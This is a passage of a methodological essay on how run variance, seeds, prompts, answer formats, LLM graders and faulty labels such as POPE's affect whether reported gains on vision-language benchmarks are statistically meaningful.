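Pooling several models narrows the interval for σ, provided that the models have similar run variance. SR tested LLaVA-1.5 and four sizes of InternVL2.5 on POPE's adversarial split. Averaging the five squared deviations and taking the root gives σ = 0.29, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42. A difference of about 0.8 points between single runs on that split would then be significant.

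Comparisons between two standard deviations are even less certain. With five runs each, one can be three times the other by chance. SR reports that variance on MM-Vet grows with model size. The standard deviation does rise when the seed varies between runs, from 0.63 for the 1-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 through 0.80 and 1.22 to 3.09 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But with a fixed seed it falls, from 1.65 through 1.25 and 1.20 to 1.06. One unusual run may well have inflated the 3.09 figure, and with it the 8.6-point threshold.

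Some averages in the paper point to problems other than run variance. InternVL2.5-8B averages 55.7 on ChartQA in the five-seed runs and 79.7 in the fixed-seed runs. The deviation is below one point in both sets, so retraining cannot explain a gap of 24 points. A copying error or a change in the evaluation is far more likely, especially since the 4-billion-parameter model scores 79 in both sets.

LLaVA-1.5 also scores lower in the fixed-seed runs, by 3.0 points on TextVQA, 2.6 on POPE's random split and 1.4 on GQA. The average for any one seed should usually lie within about two standard deviations of the five-seed average. On GQA it is nearly seven away, so the set-up probably changed between the two sets of runs, which makes their deviations harder to compare. The text also mentions jumps of up to 5% on DocVQA from non-determinism alone. A five-point spread among five runs would require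 a standard deviation of at least 1.6, but the largest fixed-seed value on DocVQA is 0.46.

SR also tried to reduce the variance with cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option instead of asking for an option letter. The deviation fell on six of eight test sets, but LLaVA-1.5's average on SEED-Bench fell from 66.4 to 48.6 and its deviation there more than doubled. The largest drop in deviation was from 0.90 to 0.18, on POPE's popular split. But the main results give 0.20 for the same model and split with ordinary scoring, so most of that drop may come from an unusually high starting figure.

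### Seeds that do not change the data order

A paper can report several seeds and still miss part of the variation between runs. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) modified LLaVA-1.5 to process image tokens in fewer layers and trained the 7-billion-parameter version with three seeds. The runs scored 85.7, 85.5 and 85.5 on POPE, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then found that the seed had not been passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order. The seed did change the initial weights and dropout (randomly switching off connections during training).

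Liu and Wu disclose this and reasonably call their deviations a lower bound on the full seed variance. It is unclear how much of the variance they missed. Their deviation on POPE is lower than the 0.20 to 0.37 that SR found for LLaVA-1.5, but they trained only 3% of the weights, which may make the runs more alike. Their remedy is one line of code that sets every random-number generator just before training starts. A simple check is to print the first few training examples in each run. If these match across seeds, the data order has not changed.

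### Noise from sampled answers

When a model samples its answers, Wang divides the uncertainty in its score into two parts. For right-or-wrong marking, with u again as the chance of answering a given question correctly and p as the average accuracy,

total variance p(1 − p) = variance of u between questions + average of u(1 − u)

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Suppose a model scores 50%. If it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, all the variance is data noise, and asking again won't change the score. If it has an even chance of getting each question right, all the variance is prediction noise. The total variance is 0.25 per question in both cases.

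Averaging K answers to each question divides the prediction noise by K but doesn't change the data noise. Greedy decoding removes the prediction noise but increases the data noise, because it turns each question's expected score u into 0 or 1. On CRUXEval, a test about the behaviour of short programs, Wang found mostly data noise when models sampled at low temperature and mostly prediction noise at high temperature. The total noise was about the same in both cases.

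Averaging helps most in a paired comparison, where much of the data noise cancels and most of the remaining noise is prediction noise. For two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

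Averaging several answers per question can help more when the comparison is between two versions of one model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and found about six times as much prediction error as data error. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer. On a vision-language benchmark, the gain from averaging depends on how often a model changes its answer when asked again.

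Averaging also changes what the score measures. Wang imagines two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. With enough repeated answers, this difference would be statistically significant, as would any real difference, however small. But if each model took a majority vote over many answers, both would score 100%. A significant difference may therefore still be too small to matter.

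When a checkpoint answers the same questions repeatedly, sampling affects each question separately, so the answers to individual questions are enough to estimate prediction noise precisely. A new training seed can shift many answers together. Measuring that shift requires training the model again, because repeated answers from one checkpoint provide no information about training variance.

### Are the items or the training runs the larger source of error?

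Two recent papers appear to contradict each other on how much scores vary between runs. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) test vision-language models on fixed-camera footage and call item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty. When they ran Qwen3-VL-8B with three different seeds, its scores deviated by less than 0.5 points on all five tasks they measured. The confidence interval from item sampling was much wider, at ±7.6 points for the same model on a task with 163 items.

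Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned text models to reason in Greek and concluded that training variance is the larger error. They trained a small add-on to the model three times with the same configuration, changing only the seed, which set the add-on's initial weights and the data order. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret from single runs.

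Bhat and colleagues re-ran greedy decoding on one finished checkpoint, so their results could not reflect training variance. That is enough for a leaderboard, which compares existing models on this kind of footage. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted to know which recipe produces better models, so they had to repeat the training.

In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) write the variance of a score as the sum of evaluation noise, which comes from the limited number of test items, and training instability, which is how much true accuracy varies between models trained with the same method. Comparing training methods involves both terms, but comparing finished models involves only evaluation noise.

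Even for methods, either the variation between runs or the sampling error from test items can be larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare a 7.7-point range across three runs with a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points, which slightly overstates the contrast because a range and a half-width are different measures. The comparable figures are a standard deviation of 4.4 between runs and a standard error of about 1.7 from items. With only three runs, the interval for that standard deviation goes from 2.3 to 27.7, but even its lower end is above 1.7. For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's adversarial split, the error from items is larger, at 0.67 against 0.37 between runs. On VizWiz, the variation between training runs is larger, at 1.4 against 0.8 from items.

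### Do retrained models really differ in quality?

Scores can differ between training runs even when no run has produced a better model. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. With full-length training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images, and the standard deviation was 0.15. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so they had happened to do well on those particular images and were hardly better in general.

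This is because the networks made nearly independent errors. Each run got the easy images right, and its result on each hard image was like the toss of a weighted coin. A simulation based on this model gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the real runs. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores. A theorem in the paper shows that, on average, the variance in test scores is at least as large as the variance in true accuracy.

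Independent flips leave a signature that one can check. If two runs of the same method disagree on a share d of N items, and each item flips independently of the others, then

σ(run) = √(d / 2N)

The formula can be checked against *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025), which reports results for RoBERTa-large, an older text model, fine-tuned with five seeds per task. On QNLI, which has 5,463 yes-or-no items, pairs of runs disagreed on 3.2% of the answers. The formula predicts a deviation of 0.17 points, and the measured deviation was 0.16. On MultiRC, which has 4,848 items, pairs of runs disagreed on 24% of the answers. The formula predicts a deviation of 0.5 points, but the measured deviation was 12.2 because some runs had produced much worse models.

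The same reasoning applies to LLaVA-1.5. Independent flips would produce its standard deviation of 0.37 on 3,000 POPE questions if two runs disagreed on about 8% of them. That is plausible for a model with a score of 84, so the runs need not differ in quality. On VizWiz, a standard deviation of 1.38 on 4,000 questions would require more than 100% disagreement, which is impossible. Even the low end of the interval for σ would require 55%, more than two models with unrelated errors would show at that accuracy. Something must have shifted many answers together. One possible cause is that the model labels questions unanswerable more readily in some runs than in others, since over a quarter of VizWiz questions are unanswerable.

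Fine-tuning a large model can also fail outright in some runs. Jordan found large differences in true accuracy between fine-tuning runs of BERT-large, another text model, but not between runs of the smaller BERT-base. In the Greek experiment, the run that scored 68.7 failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Its lower score reflects a real fault in the model, though the fault may be more in following instructions than in reasoning.

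### Combining the two errors

Suppose a team trains each of two methods k times and compares the averages. Run variance contributes σ²/k for each method, or 2σ²/k for the difference. Adding the item-sampling error gives

SE² = SE²(items) + 2σ²(run) / k

Suppose two methods disagree on 10% of the 3,000 questions in POPE's adversarial split. The standard error from items is then 0.58 points. For σ we use the LLaVA-1.5 figure of 0.37, treating F1 as if it were accuracy. With one run of each method, the combined standard error is √(0.33 + 0.27) = 0.78, and a gain must reach 1.5 points to be significant. With five runs of each, the 0.27 falls to 0.055, which lowers the standard error to 0.62 and the threshold to 1.2. Unlimited runs would lower the threshold only to 1.1, the level set by item sampling alone. Eve and colleagues show that some error of this kind remains even when researchers divide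 the data afresh for every run, because all the runs share one finite dataset.

The formula counts some of the variation twice. An item that flips at random between training runs counts as one of the disagreements that determine the item-sampling error, and it also contributes to σ, which researchers measure on the same items. If all the run variance came from independent flips, the first term would already include it, and the correct threshold with one run each would be 1.1 points instead of 1.5.

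The overcount is larger with five runs, because averaging also reduces the variance that flips add to the first term. In the example, flips would account for 0.27 of the item variance of 0.33. Dividing the 0.27 by five, adding the remaining 0.06 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.34.

| Runs per method | Threshold if both errors are added in full | Threshold if run variance is only independent flips |
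|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

The formula therefore gives a cautious upper estimate, which is nearly exact when retrained models differ in overall quality. A team with several runs can avoid most of the double counting by averaging each item's score over the runs before calculating the paired standard error. In this example, adding the run term to that smaller item error gives a threshold of 0.8 points with five runs. A reader with only single scores and a published σ can compute both versions of the threshold. A gain above the higher threshold is significant either way, and a gain below the lower one is weak evidence for the method.

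### How many runs to make

To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at the 5% level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each method needs about

k = 2 × (3.24 σ / Δ)²

runs. With their deviation of 4.4, this means 11 runs per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and 40 to detect 3.2, which they could not afford. For 80% power, 2.8 replaces 3.24. With LLaVA-1.5's deviation on POPE's adversarial split, a one-point difference then takes three runs per method and a half-point difference nine. On MM-Vet, even a one-point difference takes 19.

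These figures assume that σ is known. If a team must estimate it from its own few runs, the requirement is stricter, because a small sample can underestimate the deviation by chance. With two runs per method, the gap between the averages must be 4.3 times the estimated deviation to be significant. With three runs it must be 2.3 times, and with five 1.5 times. A second run can therefore help reveal that a score is unstable, but two runs per method are too few for a good significance test.

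After about five runs, the threshold usually depends more on the number of benchmark items than on further runs. On MM-Vet, with 10% disagreement and σ = 1.08, the formula gives a threshold of 5.2 points for one run each of the method and baseline, 4.5 for three runs each, and no less than 4.2 however many runs are added. A longer benchmark would lower the threshold more than a fourth run would. On GQA, three runs lower it from 0.8 to 0.6 points, which is worthwhile if the expected gain is that small. At LLaVA-1.5's 26 hours per run, five runs of both a method and its baseline take roughly 11 days on one machine.

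The baseline needs repeated runs too. If the new method has k runs and the baseline has only one published score, the run term is σ²(1/k + 1), which never falls below σ². Averaging five runs of the new method against a single baseline run lowers the threshold from 2.77σ to 2.15σ at best. The comparison should also use the average, because the best of five runs will overstate what the method usually achieves.

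Methods that change only the decoding rule need no retraining, so researchers can compare the old and new rules on the same checkpoint. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs then differ only by small hardware effects. Evaluating one LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint five times therefore shows only how the rule works on that checkpoint. To see whether the gain is likely to carry over to other models, researchers can test the rule on several separately trained base models, which takes the place of repeating the training run.

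## Would the gain survive a different prompt, grader or answer key?

To score a model, a team must choose a prompt, an image size, a rule for reading the model's output and an answer key. Any of these choices can raise one model's score more than another's. Adding questions or training runs does not remove this effect, because the same choices apply to all of them.

If a choice adds the same number of points to both models, the gain stays as it was. What matters is how differently the two models respond:

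measured gain = average gain over reasonable set-ups + (shift of new model − shift of old model)

A model's shift is the difference between its score in the chosen set-up and its average score over all reasonable set-ups. When a team copies its baseline's score from another paper, the baseline's shift and the new model's shift come from different set-ups, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

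### Marker style and image compression

Many BLINK questions refer to points marked on the image. Feng and colleagues tested whether the markers' appearance affects the score. Their default marker was a small red circle with its label above, and the 16 alternatives differed in colour, shape, size or label position. Nine models answered the same questions about the same images with each marker.

A paired bootstrap compared each model's results with the default marker and an alternative, to separate the marker's effect from the luck of which questions were included. For every model, at least one marker made a significant difference. That alone is weak evidence, since 16 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. The size of the effects is more convincing. The largest swing was 21%, and on VPBench's point-matching task, smaller label text lowered Llama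 4 Scout's score by more than ten points and moved it from third place to sixth.

The team also reports a ratio meant to compare marker variance with sampling variance. Its numerator is the variance of the paired difference across resamples, which depends mostly on how many answers change rather than on how far the marker moves the score. For a model with 80% accuracy, a marker that flipped 20% of the results, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, would leave the score unchanged but give a ratio of 1.25, above the team's threshold of 1.

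The paper's best-known example is InternVL3-8B on BLINK's depth task. With the default marker, the model scores 76.5% and ranks fourth of nine. With a square marker it scores 63.5% and ranks eighth, and with a larger font it scores 77.7% and ranks third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's introduction credits the square marker with the rise, but the printed scores show a fall with that marker.) The test has 85 items, so the rise is one correct answer, which is no evidence of a marker effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one answer with the larger font, which was enough to put it behind. The fall is eleven correct answers, which is a serious effect, but the paper describes choosing the marker and the question set together, so the marker may not account for all of it.

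Feng and colleagues also saved the images at four JPEG compression settings. People can hardly see a difference at a quality of 70 or above, yet the model ranking on BLINK's depth task changed considerably, while only one pair of models swapped places on MME. The team attributes the larger change on BLINK to the finer visual detail the depth task requires, but BLINK's small test size is another likely cause. The team reports ranks rather than accuracies for this experiment, so it is unclear how much compression affected accuracy.

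No marker was best or worst for all models, so marker effects do not simply cancel when two models are compared. Two variants fine-tuned from the same base model probably respond to markers more similarly than two unrelated models do, unless the new method's training data contained images marked in the benchmark's style.

### Prompt wording

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested ten models with 61 different prompts on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Changing the prompt moved accuracy by up to 15%, while repeated runs of the open models on MMStar had a standard deviation below 0.3 points. The 15% figure overstates the risk from ordinary rewording, because some prompts were meant to disturb the model. One was an instruction to act as a careless student, and another included the suggestion that option A had a 25% chance of being right.

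A fairer comparison is between the simplest prompt and the trimmed mean, which is the average over all prompts after dropping the highest and lowest tenth. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, InternVL2.5-38B beat GPT-4o by 59.3 to 53.5 with the simplest prompt, but the two were level on the trimmed mean, at 57.9 and 57.8. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead of 5.8 points on 1,730 questions is almost five standard errors, so it would have easily passed a significance test. The simplest prompt can also hide a gap. On MMStar, Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B were tied with the simplest prompt, at 56.0 and 55.9, but Qwen2-VL led by 2.4 points on the trimmed mean.

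Ismithdeen and colleagues found that most open models scored higher with the simplest prompt than they did on average across prompts, perhaps because their training data contained similar wording. Fine-tuning on instructions in a benchmark's exact format could raise a model's score in the same way, without improving its ability to interpret images.

Ordinary rewording also changes many individual results. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "Give a short exact answer only" and "Provide a brief, exact answer". These harmless rewrites flipped 6% to 23% of results from right to wrong or the reverse. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the average, but not perfectly. If 15% of 1,000 results flip at random, the score typically moves by about 1.2 points.

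Choosing one good prompt does not remove the effect of wording on scores. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) reports that wording significantly affected scores on 12 datasets but not on four, and that the best prompt varied by dataset. It therefore spreads several prompts evenly over the questions and averages the results.

### Answer options

In multiple-choice tests, models are often biased toward options in certain positions, such as the first. Circular evaluation removes most of this bias from the score by asking each question several times with the options rotated and giving credit only if the model is right every time. On four-option questions, a model that always picks A then scores zero instead of about 25%.

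Even with option order controlled, the formatting of the options can change the score. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on five datasets with 48 equivalent formats, varying the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the mark after or around each label, and the separator between options. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LLaVA-OneVision's score differed by almost 50 points between two formats, moving it from second-lowest to first.

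They traced much of this to tokenization. A model's tokenizer may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so that the token "A" never appears in the prompt, although the model has to output it. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL lost accuracy when this happened, while Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did not. MMMU uses the "(A)" format. Two LLaVA-1.5 variants with the same tokenizer should share most of the loss. But a paper that replaces the language model usually replaces the tokenizer too, and may credit its method with a gain that came from how the new tokenizer splits "(A)".

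Effects this large are not typical. Rosenthal and colleagues also picked the best format for each model on one benchmark and applied it to the others. On A-OKVQA, this raised three models' scores by 41 to 65 points over the dataset's standard format and changed the other four by less than 2.5 points. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, no model's score moved by more than 2.8 points, though a shift of that size is still large compared with a claimed gain of two points.

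In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored from 72.7% to 81.7% on V\*Bench depending on the format, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored from 78.9% to 81.5%. The larger model was ahead in 41 of the 48 formats. That count is better evidence of how the two models compare than their scores in any one format, though all 48 comparisons use the same 191 items and so share their sampling error.

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice benchmark changes the task. When the data company DatologyAI removed them from AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams, the average accuracy of 27 models fell from 77.6% to 40.5% (*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, 2026). Rosenthal and colleagues found that model rankings with and without options had a correlation of 0.67 on V\*Bench but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no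 relation. A gain on a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore partly reflect better handling of options.

### How a program reads the answer

POPE needs only a yes or a no, but there are several ways to get one from a model. *RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on 500 questions from POPE's adversarial split. All three use the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its answer. The first compares lower-case "yes" with "no", the second also allows other spellings such as "Yes", and the third rewrites the question with options A and B and compares the letters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

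| Model | "yes" or "no" | Any spelling | A is yes, B is no | A is no, B is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL leads TinyLLaVA by 2.8 points in the first column and by 36.2 in the last, although the images, objects and trained weights are the same throughout. The two small models' errors seem to come more from the option letters than from the pictures. When Zeng and colleagues swapped the letters in an earlier run of SmolVLM-256M, 401 of its 500 answers changed, compared with 7 of 487 for Qwen2.5-VL.

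Many individual answers can also change while the overall score barely moves. On 104 yes-or-no questions about charts, SmolVLM-500M gained one point when the team switched the answer format from words to letters, but 40 answers went from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong.

Most evaluations let the model write out an answer and then search the text for it, so the score depends on the search rule. In *Learning to Look* (2026), a model that reasoned at length before answering scored 8.9% on MMMU with the default rule of VLMEvalKit, a widely used evaluation toolkit. The rule could not find the answer in most outputs and counted them as wrong. The team then applied a better set of rules to the same saved outputs, and the score rose to 55.1%. Under the default rule, training the model to reply with a single letter could have appeared to add more than 40 points.

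Smaller versions of this problem are harder to notice. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accepting correct answers embedded in extra text raised Molmo's score on ChartQA from 58.0% to 61.6%, but raised Qwen2.5's score on CLEVR, a test with computer-generated scenes, by only 1.1 points. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) scored three models' MMStar answers twice, once with a letter-matching rule and once with a language model. The results differed on 229 answers, all from GPT-5-nano, which answered about 10% of the questions in free prose. The other two models kept to the answer format, and their scores were the same with either method.

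Short-answer benchmarks often check a model's answer against a list of accepted strings. Ye and colleagues describe a model that read "Air France" on an aircraft and got no credit because the key had "Airfrance". They used a language model to recheck the answers that the official scoring had rejected, and human reviewers agreed with 97.6% of the answers it accepted. Counting those answers as correct raised scores by an average of 9.2 points on ST-VQA, 4.9 on TextVQA and 2.4 on DocVQA, three tests of reading text in images.

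These averages measure how much the official scores understate accuracy, but only differences in the correction between models affect a comparison. On ST-VQA the correction ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 points, so string matching could distort a gap between two models by up to 3.3 points. The largest possible distortion was 2.7 points on TextVQA and 1.5 on DocVQA. Among the four open models, the correction changed the order only twice, each time by swapping two adjacent models. The broad ranking is therefore fairly safe, but a two-point gain on ST-VQA or TextVQA may come from answers that match the expected wording more often.

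### Toolkits and image resolution

Toolkits such as VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval bundle prompts, answer extraction and scoring, so switching toolkits can change all three. Even two results from the same toolkit may not be comparable. *Learning to Look*, for example, used VLMEvalKit with its own extraction rules and only 500 POPE questions. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a gain on 500 questions has to reach 2.8 points to be significant, compared with 1.1 on a full split. SR's two averages for InternVL2.5-8B on ChartQA differ by 24 points, which suggests how much scores can change when something in an evaluation changes unnoticed.

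The remedy is to rerun the baseline with the same settings as the new model. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which presents a small model, reran every competitor with a single VLMEvalKit configuration. This keeps the prompts, answer extraction and metrics the same for all models, although they may still suit some models better than others.

Image resolution also differs between evaluations, because many current models accept images of many sizes. *MindVL* (2025) describes a search for the best image size at test time. Shrinking the images significantly improved the model's MME score. On OCRBench, a text-reading test, a moderate minimum size worked best, because very small images were unlike the training data and enlarging them too much introduced blur. The same minimum had no detectable effect on DocVQA, where most images were already larger. If a team searches for the best size for its own model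 but runs the baseline at a default size, part of the gain comes from the search. *Res-Bench* (2025) tests each of eight models at 12 resolutions, so its results don't depend on a single size.

### When a language model does the grading

String matching does not work for open-ended answers, so MM-Vet and many tests of hallucination and safety use a language model to grade them. MM-Vet's grader, GPT-4, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. If an answer contains the expected words along with extra details, the grader cannot check whether those details are in the image.

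Repeated gradings of the same answers usually give similar averages. *GraphVerse* (2026), a test of reasoning about drawn networks, had GPT-5.1 grade one model's answers twice on five tasks, and the scores changed by −0.5 to +0.2 points. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which grades safety awareness and helpfulness in conversations with images, repeated the grading three times and found very small standard deviations for most models. Scores for individual pieces of work vary more. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), three gradings of the same project differed by almost 2 points for GPT-6 Sol and by 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. About half of the score changes that followed a third round of work were smaller than the grader's variation.

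The two findings are compatible because averaging over many items reduces independent noise. If the mark for each MM-Vet answer varied by 10 points from one grading to the next, the average over 218 answers would vary by only 0.7.

Replacing the grader changes scores modestly when answers are short and a reference answer is available. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, regrading 3,384 answers with three other graders changed overall accuracy by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.8 points. On *GraphVerse*, a grader from another developer changed scores by −0.4 to +0.7. *VisionPsy-Nano* reports that three graders gave different absolute scores but the same order and the same average margin between models. A gain that remains when the grader is replaced is unlikely to depend on one grader's biases, though graders may share some biases.

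Graders differ much more when they rate quality on a scale. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025), the open model LLaMA-VID typically gave every candidate marks above 3.70, while GPT-4o gave LLaMA-VID's own answers between 1.77 and 2.48. A grader that gives nearly every model the same high mark can hide a real improvement.

A new version of the same grader can shift scores too. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared the scores that two releases of GPT-4o gave to identical answers. The August 2024 release scored them 6% higher than the May release, largely because it tended to award 1.0 instead of 0.9 to nearly correct answers. Both releases ranked the models in the same order, so comparing models graded by the same release would have been sound. But if researchers grade their own model with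 the newer release and copy a baseline score from the older one, the change of grader alone raises their model's score by 6%. For LLaVA-1.5, which scores about 31 on MM-Vet, that would be 1.9 points, or four questions.

Models other than GPT-4o have this problem too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that one upgrade within a model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and a provider withdrew another version before the study ended. A team can protect a comparison by saving the baseline's answers and grading them again alongside the new ones.

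### Biases that favour one model

A grader's bias is most harmful when it favors or penalizes something the new method changes, such as answer length or style. Preference tuning, for example, may make a model's answers longer. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests vision-language graders for length bias by checking whether they prefer a longer wrong answer to a shorter right one. It also tests for position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second.

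Graders can also be too lenient. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) compared a language-model grader with fixed rules and found that they agreed on 86% to 96% of answers for most models. Of 3,908 answers that the grader accepted and the rules rejected, 52% had no clear connection to the correct answer. The rest included near misses for which the rules were arguably too strict.

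This kind of bias is more likely to be mistaken for a real gain on a larger test set. Suppose two models are equally good, but the grader's bias toward long answers gives one of them an extra 1.5 points. If the models' results differ on 10% of items, the standard error on 218 items is 2.1 points, and the gap is not significant. On 10,000 items the standard error is 0.3 points, and the false gain is almost five standard errors.

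A grader that agrees closely with human raters can still produce a false gain. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated researchers applying ordinary significance tests to a grader's raw scores. The tests produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement on numerical marks, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a precise grader adds little random noise, so even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant.

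Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human marks to estimate and subtract the bias. In its simplest form,

corrected gain = gain according to the grader on all items + average of (human gain − grader's gain) on the human-marked items

If the new model leads by 4 points under the grader, but the grader overstates that lead by 3 points on the items that people also marked, the corrected gain is 1 point. The correction also has sampling error. If people and the grader disagree about which model did better on 10% of the items, the standard error is about 3 points with 100 human-marked items. That many items are enough to detect a badly biased grader, but confirming a two-point gain would take closer to 1,000.

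### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its answers from COCO's object annotations, and some of those are wrong. To build RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 images and agree on a label for each question. Of POPE's yes answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of its no answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The wrong yes answers typically came from confusing similar objects, such as labelling a scooter as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. The wrong no answers were mostly cases where annotators had overlooked small or half-hidden objects. The ambiguous answers depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

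RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. Neuhaus and Hein then scored 17 models with both sets of labels. The table shows two of the models, with counts averaged over the three splits.

| | InternVL2.5-26B, POPE | InternVL2.5-26B, RePOPE | Ovis2-4B, POPE | Ovis2-4B, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present objects affirmed | 1,402 | 1,168 | 1,294 | 1,124 |
| Present objects denied | 98 | 12 | 206 | 56 |
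| Absent objects affirmed | 217 | 215 | 86 | 84 |
| F1 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 89.9 | 94.2 |
| Rank of 17 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Correcting POPE's labels turned InternVL2.5-26B's 0.2-point lead over Ovis2-4B into a 2.9-point deficit. Under the old labels, Ovis2-4B had 206 errors for denying objects that were marked as present, and only 56 of these remain under the new labels. Ovis2-4B answers yes less often than InternVL2.5-26B, and the old labels had counted it wrong for rejecting scooters and parsley. InternVL2.5-26B had fewer errors of this kind to correct, and its number of false yes answers hardly changed on average.

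The counts also show that InternVL2.5-26B earned some of its points by hallucinating. About 140 of the 1,500 questions labelled "yes" concern objects that are not in the image, but the model answered "no" to only 98 of the 1,500. It must have been credited for affirming at least about 42 absent objects. Because of these wrong labels, a model that made no mistakes would score only about 95% on the original key, even if it matched the key on every ambiguous question. InternVL2.5-26B scored 94.7% on the random split, close to that ceiling, where higher scores increasingly reflect agreement with the annotators' mistakes.

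### When a label error cancels

A wrong label doesn't change the gain if both models give the same answer, because it raises or lowers both scores by one item. Many of the suspicious labels in other benchmarks are of this kind, and lower the scores of the models tested without changing the gaps between them. DatologyAI looked for bad questions among those that all 27 of its models had failed, and discarded 24% of MMMU-Pro and 17% of ChartQA Pro as mislabelled, ambiguous or unreadable. Degtiarev and colleagues flagged 134 of MMStar's 1,500 questions because the readable answers from their three models all agreed with each other but not with the key. They call these only candidate errors, since models often make the same mistake. When two of the three were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases.

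The error matters when the two models give different answers. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label then gives the point to the wrong model. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with how the models differ, then

measured gain = (1 − 2ε) × true gain

POPE's overall error rate of 5.5% would shrink a true gain of 3 points to 2.7. Errors of this kind make a method look slightly worse than it is, but they cannot create a gain where there is none.

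POPE's errors are over five times as common among the yes-questions, so they are not of this kind. Suppose a method stops a model from affirming 60 absent objects, a true gain of 2 points on 3,000 questions. If 40 of the 60 are lookalikes that the key labels as present, the method loses credit on 40 questions and gains it on 20, so its measured accuracy falls by 0.7 points. A method that instead led the model to affirm those 60 objects would seem to gain 0.7 points while making hallucination worse. The paired tests from earlier sections would not detect this, because they use the same faulty key.

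Papers still use POPE's original labels. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) presents a faster way to answer questions that need zooming in. With one of its two large models, the method beats the best competitor by 0.4 to 1.3 points on POPE's three splits. Ding and Zhang examined the wrong answers their small model gave without help from the large one, and found that RePOPE had corrected or removed the labels for most of them. Relabelling moved the gap between InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-4B by 3.1 points, more than twice SpecLook's largest lead. Checking a POPE gain against the corrected labels requires only the saved answers of both models.

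## How much of a gain can come from reporting the best of many results?

Choosing the best of ten equally good versions of a model adds about 0.6 points on a POPE split and 2.3 points on MM-Vet, if any two versions disagree on 10% of the items. An ordinary paired test does not allow for this, because it assumes the team chose both models before seeing their scores.

### How many results lie behind one table

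Suppose a team tries four values of a hyperparameter (a setting, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training), repeats each run with three seeds, and saves five checkpoints per run. Scoring the resulting 60 models on 14 test sets gives 840 results, of which the team reports only 14 in its paper. For POPE, the team may also choose between F1 and accuracy, and between one split and the average of three. It may also choose among several published scores for the baseline.

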